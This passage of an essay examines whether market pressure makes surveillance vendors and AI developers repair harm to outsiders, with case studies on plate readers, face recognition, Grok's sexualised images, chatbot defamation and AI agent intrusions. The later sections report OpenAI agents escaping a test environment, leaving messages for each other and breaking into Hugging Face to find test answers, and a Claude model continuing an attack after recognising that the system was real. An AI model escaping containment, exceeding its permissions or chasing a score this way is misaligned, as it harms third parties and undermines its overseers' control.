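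The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) did not pay for any of its 138 Flock cameras from its own budget. According to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), a police charity bought 49 with donations from homeowners' associations, a council district funded 39, and Flock lent the other 50 after the January 2025 fires. A department that gets cameras free has little reason to question them, and Flock loses little revenue if the department returns the borrowed cameras.

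When a contract comes up for renewal, the police can point to stolen cars they recovered, while the drivers they stopped by mistake have usually gone home. Dropping a vendor also gets harder as a city buys more from it. In March 2026 the Berkeley PAB, a police oversight board in California, warned that the city was about to put plate readers, fixed cameras, private video feeds and drones on a single Flock platform. A city in that position can't easily drop the plate readers and keep the rest.

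Buyers also learn very little about errors. In Los Angeles, most alerts come from cameras inside patrol cars, supplied by the police equipment company Axon. Its software lets an officer choose one outcome for each alert and records "no action taken" if the officer chooses nothing. When several patrol cars respond to the same plate, each may record a different outcome. The software for the department's roof-mounted cameras, which Motorola supplies, records no outcomes. The LAPD therefore couldn't compare its vendors' errors.

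### What the Los Angeles review counted

The inspector general examined August and September 2025, when the department's cameras read 210,568,103 plates. The table covers only alerts from Axon's in-car system.

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Different plates that raised an alert | 5,911 |
| Officers confirmed the match, but no action was on record | 4,575 |
| Officers confirmed the match, but the car turned out not to be stolen | 161 |
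| Stolen cars recovered | 337 |
| Arrests | 74, from 68 stops |

In all 161 cases, the cameras read the plate correctly but the hot list was wrong, so 161 out of 498 (161 + 337), about a third, is not the cameras' error rate. Cameras do sometimes misread a letter or the issuing state, but the inspector general did not count those errors, so the misread rate is unknown.

The inspector general gave the example of a plate that stays on a list after the police have recovered the car, but did not count how often this happened. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* quotes the LAPD's reply that such errors "generally result from the timing of record updates" by other police forces or by owners. Some lists also make the problem more likely, because plates added by the county sheriff stay until somebody removes them, while those that LAPD officers add by hand expire after three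 days.

A better camera would raise more false alarms from out-of-date hot list entries. If 1,000 cars on a hot list drive through a city and 50 of their entries are out of date, a camera that reads half the plates will raise about 25 false alarms, and a perfect camera will raise 50.

The 161 and 337 also leave out most of the alerts. Nobody knows how many of the 4,575 plates with no recorded action belonged to stolen cars. The categories add up to more than 5,911, so they overlap. The inspector general warned that the data were incomplete and not fully accurate.

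News reports made the findings sound more certain than they were. 404 Media wrote that police had pulled over 161 innocent people, but the review doesn't say officers stopped all 161 cars. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* said Flock had flagged the cars, but the alerts came from Axon's system. The confusion is understandable because LAPD officers search Axon's plate records through Flock's software.

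The stops can still be dangerous. In 46 of the 68 stops that led to arrests, officers used high-risk tactics, which generally means calling for backup and drawing their weapons. They could treat an innocent driver the same way if the entry for the driver's plate is outdated. Vendors don't maintain the lists, but they could reduce this risk. For example, alerts don't immediately show why a plate is listed, and vendors could add the reason and the age of the entry.

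### The vendor that Los Angeles dropped

The LAPD let its agreement with Flock expire in July 2026, just after the review came out. But the 161 alerts came from Axon, so dropping Flock did not punish the vendor responsible for those errors.

The department said it objected to Flock's data terms. Its 2023 agreement had let Flock use the recordings for any purpose. The LAPD's chief information officer, Dean Gialamas, said the sticking point was who owns the data and what happens to it. Rogelberg (2026) reported that the two sides were renegotiating less than a week after the department announced its decision. According to The Record, they had not reached a deal by early September.

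Axon's prospects, meanwhile, improved. In September, Los Angeles officials approved a three-month trial of plate readers on street lights while pursuing a ten-year contract with Axon, according to *LAPD ALPR Pilot Approved as Axon Tech Deal Heads to City Council* (2026). Rainey (2026) reported in *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program* that the city council voted 9–6 on 27 October to veto the trial, one vote short of the ten it needed.

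Punishing Axon for outdated police records would have been unfair, so this case doesn't show a buyer forgiving a vendor's mistake. But the false alerts don't seem to have determined which vendor kept the buyer's business.

### Why hundreds of places left Flock

Los Angeles was one of many places that left. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* counts cancellations, suspensions and contracts that governments declined to renew. By late August 2026 the group had recorded 214 since 2021, 165 of them in 2026, according to TechSpot (2026). Over 90 came in August. *From an $8.3 billion valuation to mass layoffs* (Overcash, 2026) reported that the total for 2026 was nearly 300 by December. The Institute for Justice, a legal advocacy group, separately counted more than 280 police agencies that had left, according to WSB-TV's *Flock lays off 391 employees after nearly 300 agencies cancel or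 drop* (2026). That is about 6% of the communities that use Flock.

The tracker does not list reasons for leaving, but the best-documented departures were mostly about access to data. In October 2025 researchers at the University of Washington reported that a Flock pilot programme had let federal agencies search local police data without the local agencies' knowledge. Curl (2026), in *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*, cited an American Civil Liberties Union count of more than 55 places that had left within a year over concerns about access by immigration officials. In February 2026 the council of Mountain View, California, voted unanimously to leave, which Lee (2026), in *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*, attributes to unauthorised access. Police officers' own misuse of the system also became a scandal, and one officer in Lufkin, Texas,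 faces 100 felony charges over it.

The closest case to a buyer leaving over a false alert is Plymouth, Minnesota, described in *My City Canceled Flock's Contract. Flock Ignored It* (Feder 2026). Police there tracked the journalist Joel Feder for days and then surrounded him and his wife with four patrol cars, because a California police department had listed the plate on the car he was driving as stolen. The council voted to cancel its Flock contract on 22 September 2026, and when Flock did not reply, the police chief had the cameras unplugged. However, Feder edits a car website and wrote about the stop for a national audience. Many other cities were also leaving Flock at the time, so his case may only have added to the council's reasons.

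Many cities punished a vendor for harm to the public, since sharing data with federal agencies also harms people who are not Flock's customers. They probably reacted more strongly to data sharing than to false alerts because it affects more voters. If police wrongly stop 50 of a city's 100,000 drivers a year, only those 50 have a bad stop to complain about, but all 100,000 may object if a federal agency can search the city's records. The cities also had reasons of their own, because they had lost control of their data and California law forbids police there to share it with federal agencies.

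Drivers' complaints reached the buyer through politics. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Flock Safety Hits Staff With Massive Layoffs* that residents protested and spoke at council meetings, and that in November voters in several places rejected Flock's cameras in local referendums. In Hirschman's terms, the public used voice and their governments used exit. State governments also intervened. Texas stopped paying for Flock cameras with state money, as any buyer could, while Florida used a power only governments have to bar every company's plate readers from state highways.

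### What it cost Flock

At first, Flock's business grew despite the cancellations. Its annual recurring revenue passed $500 million in the first half of 2026, according to *Flock Safety has been a venture darling* (Gioino, 2026). Investors valued it at $8.3 billion in April, up from roughly $7.5 billion reported earlier by TechSpot. In August a spokesperson said Flock was gaining about ten new city contracts for each one not renewed.

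ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) reported that by December Flock was cutting 391 of its 1,409 jobs after growing more slowly than it had expected. Flock has published no figure showing that its revenue fell. The 300 places that left had been paying about $30 million a year, or 6% of Flock's revenue, if they were average customers and communities supplied all of that revenue. Flock also sells to businesses, so the true figure could be lower. The controversy may have cost Flock more in new sales than in cancelled contracts, but Overcash notes that nobody outside the company knows how much of the slowdown came from politics and how much from competition.

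Some of the lost business went to rivals. Denver's council rejected a $666,000 extension with Flock in May 2025 over privacy, and less than a year later the city gave Axon a one-year, $150,000 contract for plate readers. Competition can improve safety if the rival offers better terms, but it doesn't correct outdated hot lists if the new cameras use the same lists.

Flock responded after its buyers complained. In August 2026 it announced that it would require officers to enter a case code, previously optional, for every search. It has also offered auditing software that looks for officers who misuse the system. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor who studies police surveillance, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were "better than the opposite" but that courts and elected officials should also control access. The ACLU pointed out that officers had easily got around earlier requirements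 to give a reason. It said that without independent evaluation, nobody could tell whether the auditing software worked or was "just window dressing". Flock promised another safeguard in December but didn't explain how it would work.

Pressure from buyers therefore produced changes, though outsiders can't yet judge how well they work. A case code might stop an officer from tracking an ex-partner, but it would not have helped Feder, because the officers who stopped him believed they had a real case.

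### Who pays for a wrongful arrest

Police use face recognition software to compare a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs. The software lists the people who look most like the suspect. By June 2026, there were 15 publicly known cases in the United States of police arresting the wrong person after a false match. The true number could be much higher, because police don't always tell defendants that they used the software.

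Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. His old driving licence photograph was only the ninth-closest match on the facial recognition software's list. After the case became public that June, Detroit's police chief, James Craig, said at a public meeting that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if his officers relied on it alone.

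Three months later, Detroit's council voted 6–3 to extend the contract with DataWorks Plus, which supplied the software, for about $220,000. The council had clear notice of the software's errors, but the vendor lost nothing over them. The council could reasonably have thought that better police work would solve the problem, because officers were supposed to treat a match as a lead and not as proof.

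Williams sued the city, which paid him $300,000 in 2024, more than the price of that contract extension. In the settlement, Detroit's police agreed to review their past cases and not to arrest anyone based on a face recognition result alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. These rules changed how officers used the software, which was probably the cheapest way to prevent another arrest like his.

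The sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, paid a $200,000 settlement to Randal Quran Reid, who spent six days in jail in Georgia over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. The New York Times reported that the office used software from Clearview AI, for which it paid $25,000 a year, one-eighth of the settlement.

No vendor is publicly known to have paid damages to any of the 15, although some settlements may be confidential and some cases are unresolved. Victims mostly sue the police, who made the arrest and can pay. Vendors can also argue that they told their customers to check every match. A sheriff could demand a lower price from the vendor or a promise to share the cost of lawsuits, but neither settlement is known to have led to such terms. Taxpayers or a public insurer pay for the settlements, so the officers who choose the software may barely notice the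 cost.

Clearview has compensated people for a different harm. It built its database by copying billions of photographs from the internet, and in 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement with people whose pictures it had used. Clearview couldn't afford to pay them in cash, which is an example of the judgment-proof problem, so they received a 23% stake in the company. The value of their compensation therefore depends on how well the company does.

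### A public test, before and after

Face analysis software became more accurate after researchers published its errors. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well three companies' products distinguished men's faces from women's, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. They told the companies the results and published them with the companies' names in early 2018.

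Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women, for whom the products had worked worst.

| | Named in the first study | 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
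| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first test. In the second test, none of the five companies had an error rate above 1% for lighter-skinned men, so the remaining errors fell mostly on other people. The two unnamed companies did about as badly in 2018 as the named ones had in 2017.

This is fairly strong but not conclusive evidence that naming companies made a difference. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The researchers also used the same photographs twice, so a company could have improved its software mainly for faces like those. The test measured how well software guesses a person's sex, a different task from finding a suspect in a database. Amazon raised this last objection and also said the researchers had used an outdated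 version of its product.

Lost sales don't convincingly explain the improvement. The companies acted within months, with no public sign that they had lost buyers. Investors weren't pushing either, as only about 2% of votes at Amazon's annual meeting in May 2019 supported a proposal to stop selling face recognition to governments. A year later, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the face recognition business, Amazon suspended police use of its product, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police without a national law. Police contracts were a tiny part of these companies' revenue, so they could easily give them up to protect their reputations. Clearview, which depended on police customers, kept selling.

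### The government's tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, runs tests that are closer to police work. Developers submit their algorithms voluntarily, and NIST publishes the results by name. In 2018 it reported that the best algorithm failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches of a database of 12 million people, down from 4% in 2014. By 2025 the best algorithms missed about 0.1% of people when the photographs were good, even when set to allow few false matches.

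In 2019 NIST published a study of how the accuracy of 189 face recognition algorithms varied by race, sex and age. When the algorithms compared two photographs, many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. A few of the best algorithms for searching databases showed no measurable difference in false matches. NIST's later results also vary widely between products, so a buyer that reads them can avoid the worst products.

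An algorithm with a low error rate can still lead to wrongful arrests. Suppose it has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly matching any two people. A search of 12 million photographs will produce about 12 false matches, and an algorithm with a tenth of that error rate will still produce about one. If the culprit's picture isn't in the database, everyone the search matches is innocent. Security camera images are also often much worse than the photographs in NIST's main tests.

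Accuracy improved, and those who trust the market can fairly say that no law forced developers to improve it. NIST attributed the large gains before 2018 mainly to deep neural networks, which developers were adopting for many purposes. Airports, banks and phone makers also wanted accurate face recognition, because their own customers suffer when it fails. Police benefited from software that other buyers had helped to pay for, and so did people whom less accurate software would have falsely matched.

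Public testing probably did more to narrow the gaps between groups. A police force can't easily discover by itself that a product makes more mistakes about black women, since it rarely learns which of its matches were wrong. NIST's rankings show police these differences and give vendors a reason to compete to reduce them. This market discipline depends on a public body to measure the errors.

British police show that buyers may not act on such information even when they have it. Tests for the government found that a system for searching police photographs produced many more false matches for black and Asian people than for white people at some settings. Police leaders ordered a stricter setting in 2024. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that this cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%, and that the leaders reversed the order a month later, after police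 forces complained that they were losing leads. The government has since bought a different algorithm, which showed no significant bias in independent tests. The new algorithm may protect the public without reducing the number of leads, which makes it much easier for police to accept than the stricter setting.

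## What made AI developers respond to harm to outsiders?

British police leaders dropped a safer setting because it produced fewer leads. In early 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had a similar reason not to change its chatbot Grok, since some users wanted what was harming other people. The timing of xAI's response helps to show which pressures led it to act. Timing is also useful evidence in the cases of chatbots that made false statements about named people and AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers.

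### Grok's images of real people

Grok ran both inside X, a social network owned by the same company, and as a separate app. In late December 2025, X users began asking it to edit photographs of women and children to show them in bikinis or sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that there were about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Center extrapolated from a sample and didn't check who had consented, so its figures are rough.

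Governments objected within days. India ordered X to remove unlawful images on 2 January, and Britain's prime minister threatened action on 8 January. The next day, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes the same sequence of government threats, the limit to subscribers, and a worldwide block on such edits on X. Some countries lifted their bans after xAI added safeguards, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026).

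Users showed no sign of leaving Grok. Its share of the US chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). This 3.8-point gain in the month of the scandal followed gains of about 1.1 percentage points a month over the previous 11 months. Kantrowitz (2026) noted that downloads surged just as the story broke.

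People may have come for reasons other than the images. The news may have made Grok better known, or its growth may already have been speeding up. Appfigures' *Grok Earned Almost as Much as ChatGPT in Its First Year* found that January was a strong month for AI apps generally, although that alone would not raise Grok's share. More use also doesn't mean much more money, since the app had earned only about $0.89 per download after fees.

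Larger backers didn't visibly abandon xAI either. It announced a $20 billion investment on 6 January, though the investors had probably decided before the scandal. On 12 January the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Both apps stayed, although the two companies may have pressed xAI in private.

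The paid limit reduced the harm. A news story that LexisNexis (2026) republished described a noticeable decline in explicit deepfakes. Fewer people could make the images, and those who still could were easier to identify because they had given X their payment details. But Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the limit applied only on X, and that people could still make pictures in the separate app without subscribing. Engadget said the app was reportedly still undressing people even after X blocked this on its own platform.

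The limit also made the harmful feature something subscribers paid for. Suppose 100,000 people pay $30 a month and 2% of them would cancel if they lost the feature. Removing it would cost the company $720,000 a year. In the earlier examples, lost sales gave the developer too little reason to repair a fault, but here the prospect of losing sales would be a reason to keep the harmful feature.

Musk said he didn't know of any naked images of minors made by Grok, warned that users who made illegal content would face consequences, and accused governments of looking for an excuse to censor X. His statement about minors doesn't necessarily contradict the Center's figure, which included sexualised images whether or not the child was naked.

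The people in the pictures had little power over xAI as customers, but some could sue. 9to5Mac's *Threads more popular than X on iPhone; Grok CSAM controversy intensifies* (2026) reported that the mother of one of Musk's children did so in January. xAI sued her in return, arguing that its terms of service required her to sue in Texas. Outsiders usually aren't bound by a developer's terms because they haven't agreed to them, but they lose that advantage when the developer also runs a social network they use.

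### False statements about named people

Chatbots sometimes invent accusations against real people. In May 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about gun rights, and it wrongly said that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI the next month and lost in May 2025. The Georgia judge found that the journalist had not believed the claim, that ChatGPT's warnings about errors would have made a reasonable reader doubt it, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless. Walters also conceded that he had lost no money.

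OpenAI's warnings to users protected it from a claim by someone who had never seen them. Defamation depends on how the reader understood a statement, so what a developer tells its users can defeat an outsider's claim. This makes sense when the reader checks the statement, as the journalist did, but many readers don't.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had more success against Meta. In August 2024 he learned from a screenshot on social media that Meta's chatbot had linked him to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Meta made a change after he complained, but he says the false claims continued in another form. He sued in April 2025. Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta executive, publicly apologised almost at once and conceded that the company's fix had not dealt with the underlying problem. Starbuck and Meta settled that August, and Meta took him on as an adviser on political bias and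 errors in its AI. The company did not say whether it had paid him.

Starbuck's lawsuit achieved more in days than his complaint had in eight months. But a private person with the same complaint might not have received a call. Starbuck had a large online following and political allies, and Meta was then trying to improve its relations with conservatives.

Google has faced similar claims. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued it in March 2025 because its AI search summaries falsely said that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result, and it wants more than $100 million. By that account, the error reduced Wolf River's sales but not Google's. Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 for at least $15 million. Google replied that most of his claims concerned errors in an old chatbot, which it had worked on in 2023,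 and that anyone creative enough can get a chatbot to produce something misleading. Neither suit had reached a verdict by the end of 2025.

Google reacted much faster to a senator. On 30 October 2025, Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive because the company's Gemma model had invented a rape allegation against her. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where anyone could try it. The company said it had meant Gemma for software developers, not for factual questions from the public. Developers could still use the model, and Google could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

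Developers can often satisfy a person who complains without making the model more truthful. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had helped to expose it. Users later found that ChatGPT stopped with an error when it was about to write his name. Such a block costs the developer almost nothing and protects the person who complained, but it doesn't protect the next person the model makes false claims about. It also makes the chatbot less useful to other people named Brian Hood.

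Market pressure probably protects outsiders from defamation more than any of these lawsuits do. Customers want accurate answers, and when developers make their models less likely to invent things, the models also defame fewer people. The pressure to be accurate about private individuals is weaker because few customers ask about them.

### AI agents that broke into other organisations

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It ran the tests in a closed environment, without some of the safeguards it applies for customers. Agents escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, to look for the test answers.

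Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own. It told law enforcement and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's alarm went off three days later. OpenAI connected the alarm to the attack on 20 July, then told Hugging Face and published its own role on 21 July.

In July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but its longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, shows that the company had missed earlier chances to stop it. In late May, one internal team had seen agents reach the internet and leave messages for each other, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what this meant. They closed some of the gaps and the tests resumed,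 but the agents found new ways out within days.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin checking its own tests on 23 July. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor, Irregular, had left internet access available. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic tried to contact all three organisations on 27 July. When it published its findings on 30 July, it had reached only two, and neither had noticed anything.

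Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and contrasts them with OpenAI's, in which the models broke through a barrier. The distinction is fair but incomplete, because Anthropic also reports that one older model recognised it was attacking a real system and carried on. A newer model stopped when it realised, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

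No payment to any of these victims is publicly known. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and commit $100 million of computing power, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. TechSpot reported that he wanted these instead of damages, and that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request. OpenAI did help Hugging Face investigate and gave it access to a restricted programme for defending against attacks. Anthropic said it was working to repair the damage with the organisations it had reached, but did not mention compensation.

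OpenAI paused training for two weeks, Fortune (2026) reported. It also isolated its tests more strictly and spent more on monitoring. Anthropic stopped all its cyberattack tests on the day its review began. It later paused some training and strengthened its security, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

Customers had little reason to force these changes, since OpenAI said the events had not affected their data or its products. Investors may have mattered more. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that buyers would want to know whether it could operate responsibly. She estimated that OpenAI had used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing on its investigation, though some of that may have come from its existing research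 budget.

OpenAI also had a selfish reason to act. The same agents had gained full control of one of its own research clusters, so better containment protected the company as well as outsiders, as in the CrowdStrike case, where one repair served both groups. Yet in early July, when OpenAI thought the problem was internal, it had settled for narrower repairs. Its much larger response came after the agents had harmed another company and the public knew about it.

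Courts and regulators became involved later. On 29 September a nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California. The group wants a court order against further intrusions and argues that the incident diverted the group's work and resources (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). A recent California law prevents OpenAI from defending itself by saying that the AI acted alone. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

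The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, after both disclosures. In October it sent questions to both developers because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers accidents during tests. The Commission may argue that the developers failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If that argument fails, the Act would not protect people outside the company at the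 stage when a developer runs its models with the fewest safeguards.

### What came first

The table compares four of these cases. In none of them did a visible loss of sales come before the developer's response.

| | Who was harmed | Who paid the developer | What moved first | How long the fix took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's images | Women and children in photographs | Subscribers, advertisers and businesses | Public anger and government threats | About two weeks to the paid limit and three to the block on X |
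| Meta's false claims | Robby Starbuck | Mostly advertisers | His complaint, then his lawsuit | A year from complaint to settlement |
| OpenAI's agents | Hugging Face and owners of accounts on other services | Subscribers and businesses | Hugging Face's announcement, then OpenAI's own alarm | Nearly eight weeks from the first unintended internet access to the halt in testing |
| Anthropic's agents | Three organisations | Subscribers and businesses | OpenAI's disclosure | About three months from the first intrusion to the halt in testing |

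Pressure that preceded a developer's response didn't necessarily cause it. The developer may have acted because it expected to lose customers soon, and outsiders couldn't tell. The Grok dates are the most informative, because use was rising when xAI restricted the feature, and the stricter limit followed bans and an official investigation. Fear of governments explains this better than fear of losing users. No outsider was pressing Anthropic when it started its review. It may have acted from conviction, or because it expected someone else to find the intrusions eventually.

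Developers also vary in how completely they respond. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between stopping a harm, restoring the victim to their earlier position, compensating them and preventing a repetition. The developers mostly stopped the harm and tried to prevent more of it, which also protects their future business. Compensation mainly helps the victim, and there is little sign that anyone received it apart from Meta's settlement with Starbuck, whose terms are private. Restoring victims is difficult because nobody can take back an image that strangers have already saved.

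### The harms nobody reported

These cases are famous, so all of them inevitably involved publicity. They show that developers sometimes protect outsiders without first losing sales, but not how often. In the invented example from the beginning, people noticed and traced only 9% of the harms that non-customers suffered. If there were 1,000 such harms and the developer dealt properly with 60 of the 90 that came to light, its record would look quite good at 67%, but it would have dealt properly with only 6% of all the harms.

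The agent cases suggest that much of the harm to outsiders could go unnoticed. Two of Anthropic's three victims learned of the intrusions only because Anthropic told them, and Anthropic looked only because OpenAI had published its own disclosure. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible examples of agents misbehaving, though many may have harmed nobody. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry. Bengio and colleagues say that the harm from intimate images is well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited.

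A list like this one also leaves out harms that developers prevented before release, and some developers surely prevented them because of commercial pressure to keep their customers.

### When the developer sells through somebody else

Developers often sell their models to other companies, which build them into products. Hopkins and colleagues give a hypothetical example from medicine. One company's software turns doctors' speech into written notes. A second company's model reads patients' records, including those notes, and warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first company releases an update that is better on average but mistranscribes a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The sepsis model then misses some at-risk patients, and several hospitals stop buying it.

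The hospitals have punished the sepsis company for the speech company's mistake. The speech company may not know that the sepsis model exists. The sepsis company is an outsider too, because it has no contract with the speech company to cancel. A hospital could switch to another sepsis model, but patients will be no safer if the new one uses the same faulty notes.

In the earlier example, a failure that harmed a customer cost the developer $3,360 on average, which made a $2 million fix worth buying. If the developer instead sells through an intermediary that traces its lost business to the model and switches to a rival only three times in ten, the expected loss falls to $1,008 per failure, or about $1 million a year, and the fix is no longer worth buying. For a failure that harms a non-customer, the expected loss falls from $54 to about $16.

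Hopkins and colleagues compare three kinds of market, reasoning from the example without measuring real markets. If one company owns every part of the system, it can find and repair the fault most easily, but it has little reason to admit the fault, and a hospital can't drop one part without dropping the rest. If one company makes all the models but another runs the patient records, the records company may notice that an update has caused trouble. If every part comes from a different company, hospitals can switch more freely, but the companies may not know enough about each other to locate the fault.

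xAI was close to the first kind, because the same company controlled the model and the social network. It could restrict Grok on X within days once it decided to. Anthropic's tests were closer to the third. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked that the internet was really closed, and Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Had each company waited for the other to accept the blame, the repairs might have taken much longer.

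Intermediaries can also help. A business that supplies a model to thousands of clients can threaten to move them all to a rival developer, and it may employ people who can work out what went wrong. Hopkins and colleagues accept that large buyers have real influence over model developers. An intermediary will use that influence when its own clients complain, but it has much less reason to use it for a stranger one of those clients has harmed.

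## Can markets count harm to future people?

People born in 2090 can't complain to a company today, sue it, vote on it or stop buying from it. Markets can protect them only if somebody alive now loses money when the future gets worse.

### Who might stand in for them

Many people lose money today when a company's expected profits fall, even if those profits are decades away. A share entitles its owner to part of a company's profits for as long as the company lasts. An investor who plans to sell in five years cares what the next buyer will pay, and that buyer cares about the one after, so distant profits affect today's price. This gives investors a reason to look decades ahead that few politicians have. If a company's profits grow by 2% a year and investors value money 5% less for each year they must wait for it, nearly a quarter of the share's value comes from profits more than 50 years away.

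Owners of land, forests and buildings will also get less for them if buyers expect a worse future. Life insurers sell policies that last for decades, so they have reason to study harms that develop slowly. Customers, staff and investors often care about their descendants. Managers may also act on conviction, as Anthropic's managers seem to have done when they delayed training.

However, the loss often falls on somebody other than the company that causes it. If a risky AI model made a city's land worth $1 billion less, the landowners would lose that money unless they could make the developer pay.

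Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models a similar gap. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to tasks nobody authorised. Diversion makes the remaining useful capacity more valuable, which discourages the agents from diverting more. But it also raises the probability of a loss that hits every firm. Investors allow for that loss when they decide how much AI capacity to buy, yet each treats its probability as fixed because one firm's purchases barely change it. In the basic version of the model, they can buy too much, and people would gain if all firms cut back slightly. In an example with two industries, though, the market invests too little in one of them.

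Prices are an even worse guide to the risk of extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet that it would happen.

### A billion dollars in a hundred years

Investors also discount distant losses. At 5% a year, a loss of $1 billion a century from now counts today as

$1 billion / 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ $7.6 million

A company certain to pay the whole loss would therefore spend no more than $7.6 million today to prevent it.

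Economists disagree about whether society should discount so heavily. They usually build the rate from a formula named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + ηg

Here ρ is the rate at which we care less about people's welfare just because it comes later, and g is the growth of consumption per person. The term η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments merely because they are later was "ethically indefensible".

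Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate change for the British government in 2006, largely agreed. He set ρ at 0.1%, to allow for the small chance that humanity would not survive. The American economist William Nordhaus replied that the rate should match the returns people actually get on their investments. The table applies each man's approximate figures unchanged for a century, although Nordhaus expected growth to slow over time, which would lower the rate.

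| | ρ | η | g | r | $1 billion in 100 years counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 million |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.7 million |

Nordhaus reasonably argued that if we invested $249 million at 5.5% instead of spending it to prevent the loss, our descendants would have about $53 billion in a century, far more than the $1 billion they would lose. But this helps them only if someone keeps the money invested for them and money can make up for the harm. When Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 experts for a 2018 paper, the median long-term discount rate was 2%, which would value the loss at $138 million.

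This dispute matters more to governments than to companies, because a company's calculation includes another term:

cost to the company today = share of the harm it will pay for × harm / (1 + r)ᵗ

If nobody can charge the company for the harm, the harm costs the company nothing, even at a discount rate of zero. A lower rate might encourage a harmful product, since it would make the product's distant profits worth more today.

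### A century of asbestos

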